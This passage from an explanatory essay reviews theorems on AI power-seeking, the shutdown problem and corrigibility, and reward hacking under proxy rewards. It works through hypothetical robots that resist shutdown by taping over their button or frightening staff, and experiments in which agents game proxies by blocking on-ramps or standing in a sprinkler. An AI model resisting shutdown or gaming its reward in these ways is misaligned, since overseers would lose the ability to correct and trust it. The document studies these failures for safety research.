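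Interiority doesn't have this weakness. There is no need to count goals, because every agent that cares about the outcomes at all chooses the more powerful position and will accept at least a small loss to get it. But interiority can't apply if complying leads to Off for certain and Off is one of the outcomes, because a certain outcome is always on the edge of the range. It could apply if the robot's goals were about the warehouse and not about itself. Complying might then leave it to chance whether the warehouse ends up full, half full or empty, while refusing would let the robot improve the odds of whichever it prefers. Readers of a shutdown theorem should therefore check whether the agent can value being off, or whether being off only reduces its influence.

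Tarsney accepts that inclusion and interiority are very demanding, since most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. He also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still be a convergent goal. One version of the proof uses four outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the others.

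An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1. It gets 1 in position A and 5/6 in position B. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. It gets 1/3 in position A and 1/2 in position B. Permuting the outcomes does not help predict which position agents will tend to choose, because it never turns an easily pleased agent into one that is hard to please. That prediction requires knowing how common each kind of agent is.

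The disagreement disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No expected utility maximizer would prefer any other position to absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the convergence thesis to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and less predictive in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and seeking power is risky. The theorem does not help predict which of these situations AI agents will face.

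### How strong the bias is

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts from randomly chosen desires but finds weaker tendencies. They include biases toward leaving less to chance, preserving one's desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's worries about catastrophe. Even the bias toward preserving desires is disputed, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals.

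The bias against chance can be small. Suppose an agent has three options: a certain outcome and two coin flips, each between two other outcomes. Its desires for the five outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The certain outcome is the best choice about 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if there were no bias. A coin flip averages two desires, so its expected value is less often extreme. For the same reason, the certain outcome is also the *worst* choice about 37 percent of the time.

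Tarsney and Gallow mostly disagree about which choices expand an agent's options. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could expand an agent's range of lotteries in every direction, which would make acquiring them absolutely convergent. But he admits that this requires a lot of idealization. An agent that spends years acquiring money gives up other uses of that time, so inclusion and interiority may not hold.

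Gallow also objects that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney replies that even his simplest results show that agents may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. For example, an agent that values obeying at 0.6, gaining power at 0.7 and a failed attempt at 0 will try to gain power as long as the chance of failure is below 1/7. The reply is fair, but the acceptable risk depends entirely on the utilities, which the theorem does not specify.

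### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether the theorems support the fear that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an agent might find power useful without pursuing it at everyone else's expense.

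One of Thorstad's objections is "premise shifting". The theorems of Turner and colleagues are about avoiding shutdown. Shutdown avoidance matters if an agent is already trying to disempower people, because people may be unable to switch it off. But the theorems don't show that an agent would try to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little argument for this. Their definition of power doesn't support the conjecture either, since an agent might use its power to save the whales.

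The objection seems right about disempowerment, but the shutdown results still matter, because a company that needs its robots to stop on request has a problem if they don't, whatever their other goals are.

Tarsney was responding to an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and his theorems only partly answer this objection. They cover gaining information and perhaps resources as well as survival, but he acknowledges that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone else suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. An agent with near-absolute power over matters that people care about could override their wishes, but whether it would want to depends on its goals.

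### Permuted values

Thorstad also argues that permuted values are motivationally inert, because an agent acts only on the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. With only these two options, half the permutations favor robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of 24 permutations favor a crime. But having more crimes to choose from doesn't make Thorstad much more likely to commit one. His Dreamland example, in which an agent can enter a large network of harmless states and count sheep forever, raises a similar doubt about counting states.

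The permutations matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values. Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents' goals are random or close to it, so he has no reply to this part of the objection. He does consider agents that are averse to seeking power, and suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. That seems reasonable given such ignorance, but developers who train an agent to accept shutdown know something about its preferences.

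A better reply draws on Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. Permuting the rewards for states that never came up in training is one way to represent our ignorance of what the agent will want there. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent agent would not need anything close to perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. But an agent could reach that conclusion and not care about it. Whether it would care depends on how its training generalizes to new situations, and we can't learn that by counting permutations.

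### A measure over trained agents

To turn the count into a forecast, we need to weight each set of goals by the probability that a particular training process produces it. For the warehouse robot, the forecast is the total probability of the rows in which it refuses. The theorem identifies those rows, but we need evidence about training to estimate their probabilities. A forecast for the whole industry would also have to weight each training process by the number of systems it produces.

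How much the count matters depends on how training changes the probabilities. Suppose training makes each assignment that favors Off k times as likely as each of the others. With n working states, the share of robots that refuse is

n/(n + k).

If k is 1, training has no effect, and the share is n/(n + 1), as in the count. For the company with two working states and a refusal rate of 5 percent, k is 38. If k stayed at 38, the refusal rate would rise to 34 percent with 20 working states and 84 percent with 200. But if training gave Off the highest reward 95 percent of the time regardless of the number of working states, the refusal rate would stay at 5 percent. The company could then learn nothing about its robots from the count, as Thorstad's example of the old lady would suggest.

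Researchers could test this by training many robots with the same method, moving them to new warehouses with 2, 20 or 200 working states, and telling them to stop. If refusals became more common as the number of working states grew, the count would help predict how robots trained with that method behave.

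## Reading impossibility theorems about shutdown and correction

An impossibility theorem lists conditions that each look reasonable, such as having consistent preferences and leaving the off switch alone, and proves that no agent can meet all of them. Power-seeking theorems instead concern how many goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown.

Suppose a theorist proves that conditions A to E cannot all hold together, where E is the behavior people want. Then every agent that shows E breaks at least one of A to D, and a designer can check which of those four a useful robot could do without. If A is "the agent can think one step ahead", giving it up is probably not worthwhile.

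A robot must break at least one of the theorem's conditions to leave its shutdown switch alone, but breaking one may not be enough, because the robot can still resist shutdown for a reason the theorem doesn't cover. Thornley points out in *The Shutdown Problem* that if engineers are only 30 percent sure that their robot breaks one of the conditions, they can be at most 30 percent sure that it will leave its switch alone.

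The conditions must also require the agent to be useful in some way, because otherwise the problem is easy. Thornley's example of a shutdownable agent is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. It doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't stop them.

### Five demands on a utility function

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted agents that tolerate correction, don't deceive their programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and build only other agents that do the same. As a small test case, they took an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that would do five things:

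1. Make the agent shut down when someone presses the button.
2. Give it no reason to prevent the press.
3. Give it no reason to cause the press.
4. Give it a reason to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise make it pursue its normal goal.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. If they don't press it, the agent's normal utility function applies. If they do, the agent gets a fixed payoff for shutting down, and the size of that payoff matters a great deal.

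Suppose a warehouse robot values staying on at 10 units more than shutting down, and expects a press with probability 0.5. By taping over the button, it could cut that probability to 0.1. On average this gains it

(0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4 units,

so it will give up as much as 4 units of its normal work to do it. If shutting down were worth 10 units *more* than staying on, and the robot could raise the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 by frightening the staff, it would pay up to 4 units to frighten them.

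Soares and colleagues proved in general that an agent will take an available action that lowers the chance of the shutdown button being pressed, even at some loss to itself, whenever the shutdown payoff is low enough. It will also take an available action that raises that chance, again at some loss, whenever the payoff is high enough. These theorems refute the belief that any large enough reward for shutting down would solve the problem.

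### Exact indifference

The obvious repair is to set the payoff so that the agent is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Armstrong (2010) had already suggested something similar in *Utility indifference* for an AI whose overseer holds a detonator.

A fixed payoff makes this indifference very fragile. Suppose the robot values staying on and shutting down at 50 units each, and then a new order makes staying on worth 51. Taping over the button now gains it 0.4 units, so it will do this if the taping itself loses it less than that. One extra unit on the shutdown side would instead give it a reason to get the button pressed. Soares and colleagues make the same point when they say that an agent is no use if it starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery.

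They therefore examined a payoff that adjusts itself. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown utility plus a correction, which depends on the action *a* that it took beforehand:

f(a) = E[normal utility | no press, a] − E[shutdown utility | press, a].

E stands for the expected value. If the robot expects 10 units from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, the correction is 10. If a new order raises the expected value of carrying on to 11, the correction also rises to 11. This agent provably shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed, and it will not sacrifice any of its normal work just to change the chance of a press.

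But the correction creates new problems. Suppose the robot is writing software for a fleet of forklifts and could make them obey the button too, with one extra second of work. It won't do that work, so it fails the fourth demand. If the forklifts keep driving after a press, the robot's shutdown utility falls, but the correction rises by the same amount, so the robot loses nothing.

The agent may also arrange to have its button pressed when things go badly. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a coin toss is worth 10 units to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Because the button then stays unpressed only after heads, the expected utility *given no press* is 10. The correction guarantees the same 10 after a press, so the agent builds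 the arm.

Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody yet had a solution. That conclusion is weaker than an impossibility theorem, because they ruled out particular ways of combining two utility functions and left open whether some other design could meet all five demands. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and proves that no agent maximizing a single discounted reward can meet all five across a certain class of environments.

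### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley proved more general theorems, which do not assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. Here, a run is everything an agent does up to its shutdown, and a lottery is a probability distribution over runs. Together, the theorems use nine conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. | 1, 2, 3 |
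| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. | 1, 2, 3 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses this to judge its present choices. | 1 |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers to move probability from Y to X. | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If it is indifferent between X and Y, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other. | 1 |
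| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It cares about what follows from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering. | 1 |
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, it prefers one or is exactly indifferent. | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | It is indifferent between runs with the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. | 3 |
| Patience | It will give up some utility now for enough utility later. | 3 |

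In the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the chance of a press. An agent that meets the six conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The theorem depends mainly on Better Chances, because tampering with the button makes the outcome the agent prefers more likely.

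Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares such agents to a dog that would rather eat what it picked up on a walk but drops it when told to. A robot could likewise prefer to stay on and still shut down when asked. That would meet the first demand of Soares and colleagues. But the First Theorem is about what the agent does *before* anyone presses the button, and even a dog that always drops things on request may learn to stay out of earshot.

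Thorstad also argues that fears of human extinction depend on a narrower claim than the theorem supports, namely that it is hard to build a competent agent that accepts shutdown when its actions would otherwise cause a catastrophe. An agent that cares about people might accept shutdown in that case and resist it in others. As with the power-seeking theorems, this objection limits what the result implies about catastrophe, but not about ordinary stop orders.

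The Second Theorem is about how often an agent will have a preference about shutdown. If an agent meets the theorem's three conditions and has no preference between X and Y, then it prefers anything better than X to Y, and it prefers Y to anything worse than X. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. The six possible short runs and six possible long runs make 36 short-long pairs. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the pairs. The warehouse robot's exact indifference was fragile for the same reason.

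Interfering with a button usually takes time and energy, and the Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes give up utility to do it. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose also that it doesn't mind whether it shuts down at the second step or spends that step finding nothing and shuts down at the third. Then it would rather find nothing at the first step, avoid shutdown and find 101 facts at the second than find 50 facts at the first and then shut down. In general, for every such trade-off that the agent would accept, it is willing to give up utility early on to prevent or cause a later shutdown, and a more patient agent will give up more.

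### Exits that cost too much

Thornley considers dropping each condition and finds most of these options unattractive. An agent without Backward Induction wouldn't think even one step ahead. An agent without Better Chances might not try to make a good result more likely. We could build an agent with intransitive preferences, but it is hard to see how those preferences would make it accept shutdown. Utility indifference violates Option Set Independence, and Thornley thinks this approach has some promise, but it has the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

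Impatience does work in simple cases. The three-state robot complied with a discount factor of 0.5. But the same robot would refuse to spend 2 units on a new battery that earned 1 per step afterwards, because the calculation is the same as for jamming the switch. Designers who used impatience to stop the robot from jamming the switch would also make it turn down every other investment that pays off that slowly.

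Another option is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, which would break Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley worries that this aversion might not be general enough, because an agent that has learned not to block the button could still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. He also worries that it might not be strong enough. If the aversion is worth 20 units, the robot with the tape will leave the button alone when staying on is worth 10 units more than shutdown. When staying on is worth 60 more, using the tape gains it 24 units, which outweighs the aversion, so it tampers.

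Soares and colleagues had a similar objection to penalties. They said using penalties is like adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread, instead of repairing the heating coil. The objection seems right for agents that could find ways around the penalty, but a robot with few options might never find one.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's own proposal gives up Completeness. In a companion paper, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference between any two runs of different lengths. The agents would still have preferences between runs of the same length, and these preferences would make them useful.

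Having no preference in this sense differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two identical coffees will take the one that comes with a free biscuit. Someone who can't choose between a career in music and one in medicine may still be unable to choose if the music job pays slightly more. Thornley calls this second kind of case a preferential gap. The fact-finding agent could have such a gap between the short run and the long run in all 36 pairs, and adding a fact to one run would not make it prefer either.

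A gap doesn't stop an agent from tampering with its button at random. The proposal needs a further condition, that the agent won't pay to move probability between things it has no preference between. Suppose tampering costs the warehouse robot one parcel:

| | Parcels if someone stops it early | Parcels if nobody does | Chance of an early stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 13 | 0.5 |
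| Tamper with it | 2 | 12 | 0.1 |

A robot that maximizes expected parcels tampers, because tampering gives it 11 parcels on average instead of 8. A robot with gaps compares short runs with short runs and long runs with long runs. Tampering gives it one parcel fewer in both comparisons, so it leaves the button alone. This would hold even if a long run were worth a thousand parcels more than a short one.

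The argument works only if tampering reduces the number of parcels the robot delivers. If stacking pallets in front of the button saves time, the robot delivers more parcels in runs of both lengths and will stack them there. It would block the button by accident, not to avoid shutdown, so installing several buttons in different places would probably solve the problem.

### Dominated choices

The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell have argued that agents with incomplete preferences will choose options that are worse by their own standards. Suppose the robot has a short run with 5 parcels. Someone offers to swap it for a long run with 3 parcels, and the robot may accept, since it has no preference between them. It may then swap that for a short run with 4 parcels, which leaves it with one parcel fewer than it had at the start, in a run of the same length.

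*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* responds with a rule for choosing between whole plans. The agent chooses among the plans it now finds acceptable, but never picks one that is strictly worse than a plan it could have chosen earlier. After the first swap, the robot remembers that it gave up a short run with 5 parcels, so it refuses the short run with 4. The article proves that agents following this rule avoid such losses, even under uncertainty.

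The rule raises another worry, which the article calls trammelling. At the second swap, the robot reliably keeps the long run, as if it preferred long runs. If this happened often enough, the robot might come to behave like an agent with complete preferences and start to resist shutdown. The article replies that the robot could equally well have kept the short run at the start. It compares the robot to a mule that can't choose between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, its destination is predictable, but it could have gone to the water instead. When the agent meets options it hadn't known about, some gaps in its preferences may close, but the article proves limits on how many.

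The reply seems to answer the original objection, since incomplete preferences do not force an agent into dominated choices. The proof shows a suitable rule exists, but not that a trained robot would follow it.

### A conflict beyond the exit

Giving up Completeness can lead to another impossibility theorem. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, considers a consumer who likes apples and oranges but can't always compare them. The consumer doesn't prefer trading 2 oranges for 4 apples, or 2 apples for 4 oranges, to making no trade.

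Negative Dominance says that anyone who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Lederman also assumes that more fruit is better, and that the consumer values a gamble on only one kind of fruit at its average. The conflict takes four steps:

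1. A coin flip between gaining and losing 4 apples is worth the same as no change. So is a coin flip between gaining and losing 4 oranges.
2. By Independence, an equal chance of each of these four outcomes is also worth the same as no change.
3. Add 4 oranges to the outcome that loses 4 apples, and 4 apples to the outcome that loses 4 oranges. The lottery is now better than no change.
4. Two of the outcomes now gain 4 oranges and lose 2 apples on average. The other two gain 4 apples and lose 2 oranges on average. By Independence, a coin flip between those two trades is better than no change.

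But the consumer does not prefer either trade to no change, which violates Negative Dominance. Lederman responds by weakening Independence, and he proves that the resulting theory is consistent.

This proof doesn't directly refute Thornley's proposal. If the two goods were parcels and length of run, Lederman's assumption that more is better would make the robot prefer a run that is both longer and more productive, a preference the proposal rules out. The theorem would matter for a robot that also had preference gaps between, say, speed and care, because its designers couldn't assume that the other standard conditions were still consistent with each other.

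### Training for gaps

Thornley suggests creating the gaps by giving an agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. The agent must not be able to see or remember which lengths it chose before, or it could alternate between lengths.

Suppose a perfect run earns a reward of 1, and training multiplies this by 0.9 for every earlier run of the same length in a batch of ten. A robot that always chooses long runs earns about 6.5 in total, while one that flips a coin each time earns about 8.0 on average. The robot also earns more by delivering more parcels in whichever run it chooses, so training encourages it to deliver parcels without favoring either length.

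Thornley and four colleagues tried the method on simple reinforcement learning agents and found that it worked well. This is an existence result for small agents and good evidence that training can produce the gaps in them.

Thorstad nevertheless argues that solutions to the shutdown problem have a high "safety tax", meaning that they make agents perform worse. An agent can do well at every run length and still have a high safety tax. For example, a robot might deliver 5 parcels in a short run and 20 in a long one. If it flips a coin to choose between them, it averages 12.5 parcels, while an ordinary robot would choose the long run and deliver 20. The tax would be smaller if people controlled the length of the run and the robot only had to avoid interfering with their decision.

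### Absolute priority for shutdown

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes ranking the shutdown instruction above everything else. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains can outweigh any loss. In a lexicographic ranking, no amount of lower-ranked gains can outweigh a loss on the top-ranked criterion, just as a word starting with B comes after every word starting with A, whatever its other letters. After a stop order, a robot with this ranking compares its options by whether they obey the order, and counts parcels only to break ties.

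This answers Thornley's worry that an aversion might be too weak, since no number of parcels can outweigh the priority, but it leaves open the worry about generality. The priority would have to cover decoy buttons and misleading arguments as well as open disobedience, and somebody would have to teach the robot which actions it covers. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that preferences are hard to learn from data when they depend on the instruction.

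Absolute priority can also make a robot useless. If the robot ranks even a tiny reduction in the chance of disobeying above any number of parcels, it may spend all day testing its button. Soares and colleagues warned in 2015 that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behavior at all costs might waste resources checking it repeatedly. Designers could let the robot ignore very small probabilities, but would then have to choose a threshold.

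### Agents that want to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, keep the theorems' conditions but change the desired behavior. Their agents' only final goal is to be shut down, so the agents have no reason to prevent it. People get useful work from such an agent by putting shutdown out of its reach and offering to shut it down in exchange for finished tasks.

The goal can also work as a tripwire. If developers are afraid that an agent will learn to hack, they can lock its shutdown button in a safe that only a capable hacker could open. If the agent learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down. Goldstein and Robinson add that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and that an agent that has shut down can't keep gathering resources to make sure it succeeded.

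The main objection is that an agent that wants to be shut down may behave badly to make people press the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers can then adjust the agent's surroundings and try again, for instance by making shutdown slow after bad behavior. This is reasonable for an agent in a laboratory, but less reassuring for one that could do serious harm before anyone reached the button. They also suggest using such agents only to test the development process and then deploying agents with other goals, but the deployed agents would lack the shutdown goal that serves as a tripwire. They also accept that a shutdown-seeking agent might resist attempts to remove its goal, in which case it would be shutdownable but not corrigible.

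### What would make an exit real

Thornley asks of each condition whether people could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether that agent would still be shutdownable. No condition gets a clear yes to both questions. The theorems can't answer either one, because they describe agents after training and leave out how they were trained.

In an experiment, researchers could train a robot to break one condition, move it to a new warehouse, and give it ways to interfere with its button that it had never met in training. They would then vary how much the robot loses by interfering and how much staying on is worth. In the tape example, a robot that maximizes expected utility interferes if doing so loses it less than 4 units, or less than 8 if staying on is worth 20 units more than shutdown. A robot with a limited aversion to interfering refuses until the stakes are high enough. A robot with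 Thornley's gaps should refuse whenever interfering would lose it anything, whatever the stakes.

The researchers would also have to compare how many parcels the robot and an ordinary robot deliver, because a robot that sits still passes the rest of the test. If a robot did not interfere and delivered nearly as many parcels, this way around the theorem would work for that kind of robot and training method. A company with a different system would need to run the test again.

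## Reading theorems on proxy rewards, reward hacking and reward tampering

A delivery robot rewarded for the number of parcels it delivers may score as well as its rivals while throwing half of its parcels over customers' fences. The number of parcels is a proxy reward. The true reward is a second function that represents what the designers want. Several theorems show that pursuing a proxy can lower the true reward. A reader needs to know whether such a theorem shows only that a bad case exists, or also how bad it is or how often it occurs.

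### When two reward functions disagree

The standard definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under one reward function, and J₂(π) for the total under another. The two functions are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

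J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. A tie under one function doesn't count as a disagreement. Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Equivalent functions rank all the policies in the same order, and a trivial function gives every policy the same value, so it never reverses another function's ranking.

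Theorem 1 shows that if the policy set contains an open set, any two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable are also equivalent. An open set is roughly one in which the probability of any action can be raised or lowered slightly without leaving the set. The set of all policies, including randomized ones, contains an open set. Theorem 2 is more encouraging because it shows that for a finite set of policies and any true reward, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

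As originally stated, Theorem 2 required only that at least two of the policies have different visit counts. These counts record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a missing condition, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, expected reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same along that line, because it is linear in the visit counts. Any two non-trivial reward functions must then rank the policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, so any unhackable pair is equivalent.

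The three-state warehouse robot is such a case if it can't randomize. It can only comply or block, and two points always lie on a line, so any non-trivial proxy either ranks the two options the same way as a non-trivial true reward or reverses the ranking. The correction excludes few interesting cases and doesn't change the broader conclusions of Skalse and colleagues.

### Three actions and a small loss

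Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions. The true rewards for actions one, two and three are 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy rewards are 0, 0 and 1. If the agent must pick a single action, the proxy never reverses the true ranking, although it fails to distinguish action one from action two. Theorem 2 guarantees that a proxy of this kind exists.

Now let the agent randomize:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
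|---|---|---|
| Always take action two | 1 | 0 |
| Take action one 60% of the time and action three 40% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The mixture scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, so the pair is hackable, as Theorem 1 requires. The loss in true reward is only 0.2, but under the definition the pair would also be hackable if the loss were 0.0002 or 2,000.

Other switches in this example lower the true reward by more. Moving from action two to a policy that takes action one 99 percent of the time and action three 1 percent lowers it by 0.98. But any switch that raises the proxy by half a unit or more leaves the true reward at least as high as before. An agent that maximizes the proxy always takes action three, which also has the highest true reward, so a hackable proxy can still be safe to maximize.

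Theorem 1 holds because expected reward is linear. A policy inside an open set can change in any direction. Unless expected reward increases in exactly the same direction under both reward functions, some change raises it under one and lowers it under the other.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the result still holds when the agent is restricted to policies that are close to the best by the proxy, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. In the example, suppose the agent can use only policies that score at least 0.9 on the proxy. If it takes action three 90 percent of the time and action two 10 percent, its true reward is 1.90. If it switches to action three 92 percent of the time and action one 8 percent, its proxy reward rises to 0.92 and its true reward falls to 1.84. The functions are still hackable, but no change within this set that raises the proxy reward can lower the true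 reward by as much as 0.1.

The theorem does refute the belief that a reward function is safe if its only flaw is that it leaves out some details. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows fixed cleaning plans. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the kitchen below cleaning the other two rooms when the kitchen is worth more than both together.

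Skalse and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion, that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". Hackability does follow for agents that can randomize, but the three actions show that the second part of the conclusion does not. They acknowledge elsewhere that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Their definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and well on the true reward, which an agent is unlikely to find. For example, they say that an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change along the way.

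They suggest that future work should weight each reversal by the chance that training encounters it. They also cite experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, in which optimizing a proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. This result shows how often hacking occurred, but only for proxies that the researchers had constructed by hand to study the problem.

A perfect reward function would not remove every such reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers agents that plan with a learned simulation of their environment. The simulation is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies the opposite way from their true ranking. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large policy sets, and there is no general guarantee like Theorem 2 for finite sets. The paper also proves that reversals above a chosen size cannot occur if the agent plans over a short enough horizon,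 which is more useful to a designer than knowing that some reversal exists.

### Omitted features

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how large the loss can become when a proxy leaves out something that people value. Its model world has several valuable attributes, such as a video site's ad revenue and its users' well-being. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited. A robot receives a fixed proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases it as far as it can.

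They first proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This may do no harm if the minimum is tolerable.

Their main theorem is that the person's utility will fall below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is compactness, a mathematical condition that loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

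For example, let revenue r and well-being w add up to at most 0, and let the person's utility be

−e^(−r) − e^(−w).

Each further gain in an attribute is worth less, and each further loss hurts more. The site starts with r = −1 and w = 1, which gives a utility of −3.1. The robot's proxy is revenue alone. As the robot moves resources from well-being to revenue, utility rises to −2 when both are 0, and then falls. Where it stops depends on how low well-being can go:

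| Lowest possible well-being | Final revenue | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.3 |
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| −3 | 3 | −20.1 |

The same proxy leaves the person better off in the first row, no better off in the second and much worse off in the third. The theorem guarantees that for any amount of harm, some minimum is low enough to cause it, but someone would have to study real video sites to find out whether well-being can fall that far.

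Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example illustrates how a proxy can work well at first and then do harm, but the harm is limited. Utility is the sum of four attributes of a recommendation system, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the two attributes in the proxy start at 1 and the two omitted ones at 7, utility starts at 16. Optimizing the proxy raises utility to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then lowers it to 14.1 as the omitted ones reach zero. No state within the limit has a utility below −20.

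The theorem also applies only to a proxy that never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that people can keep gaining utility if they update the proxy often enough to include what matters most at the time and the robot doesn't waste resources. The robot must also let people make the updates, and getting it to do so is part of the shutdown problem.

### Comparing against a reference policy

In Skalse and colleagues' definition, any two policies can produce a reversal, including two that nobody would use. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead compares the trained agent with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.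 The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that maximizes it.

Suppose the reference policy picks each of the three actions above with equal probability. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is then 0.87. The reference policy earns an average true reward of 1, while maximizing the proxy earns 2. The proxy is therefore hackable under the earlier definition but not under this one.

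We can add a fourth action that the reference policy never takes, with a true reward of −10 and a proxy reward of 5. The correlation is still 0.87, because it depends only on the actions the reference policy takes. An agent that maximizes the proxy takes the fourth action and earns 11 less true reward than the reference policy. Lowering that action's true reward to −10,000 would increase the loss without changing the correlation.

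Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five environments. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps to keep highway traffic moving freely. In a small gridworld, a robot assigned to water tomatoes learned to stand in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered. The table gives the median true reward in each environment. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between rows.

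| Environment | Reference policy | Optimized for the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Insulin doses for diabetes patients | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot trained on a learned reward | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 |

Optimizing the proxy did harm in all five cases, but we can't infer from this how often it does harm in general. Pan and colleagues had already presented the first three as examples of reward hacking, and the last came from a set of tests for AI safety problems. The experiments show that hacking can occur in quite detailed simulations, and they measure how large its effects are there.

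Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a bound on the true reward:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

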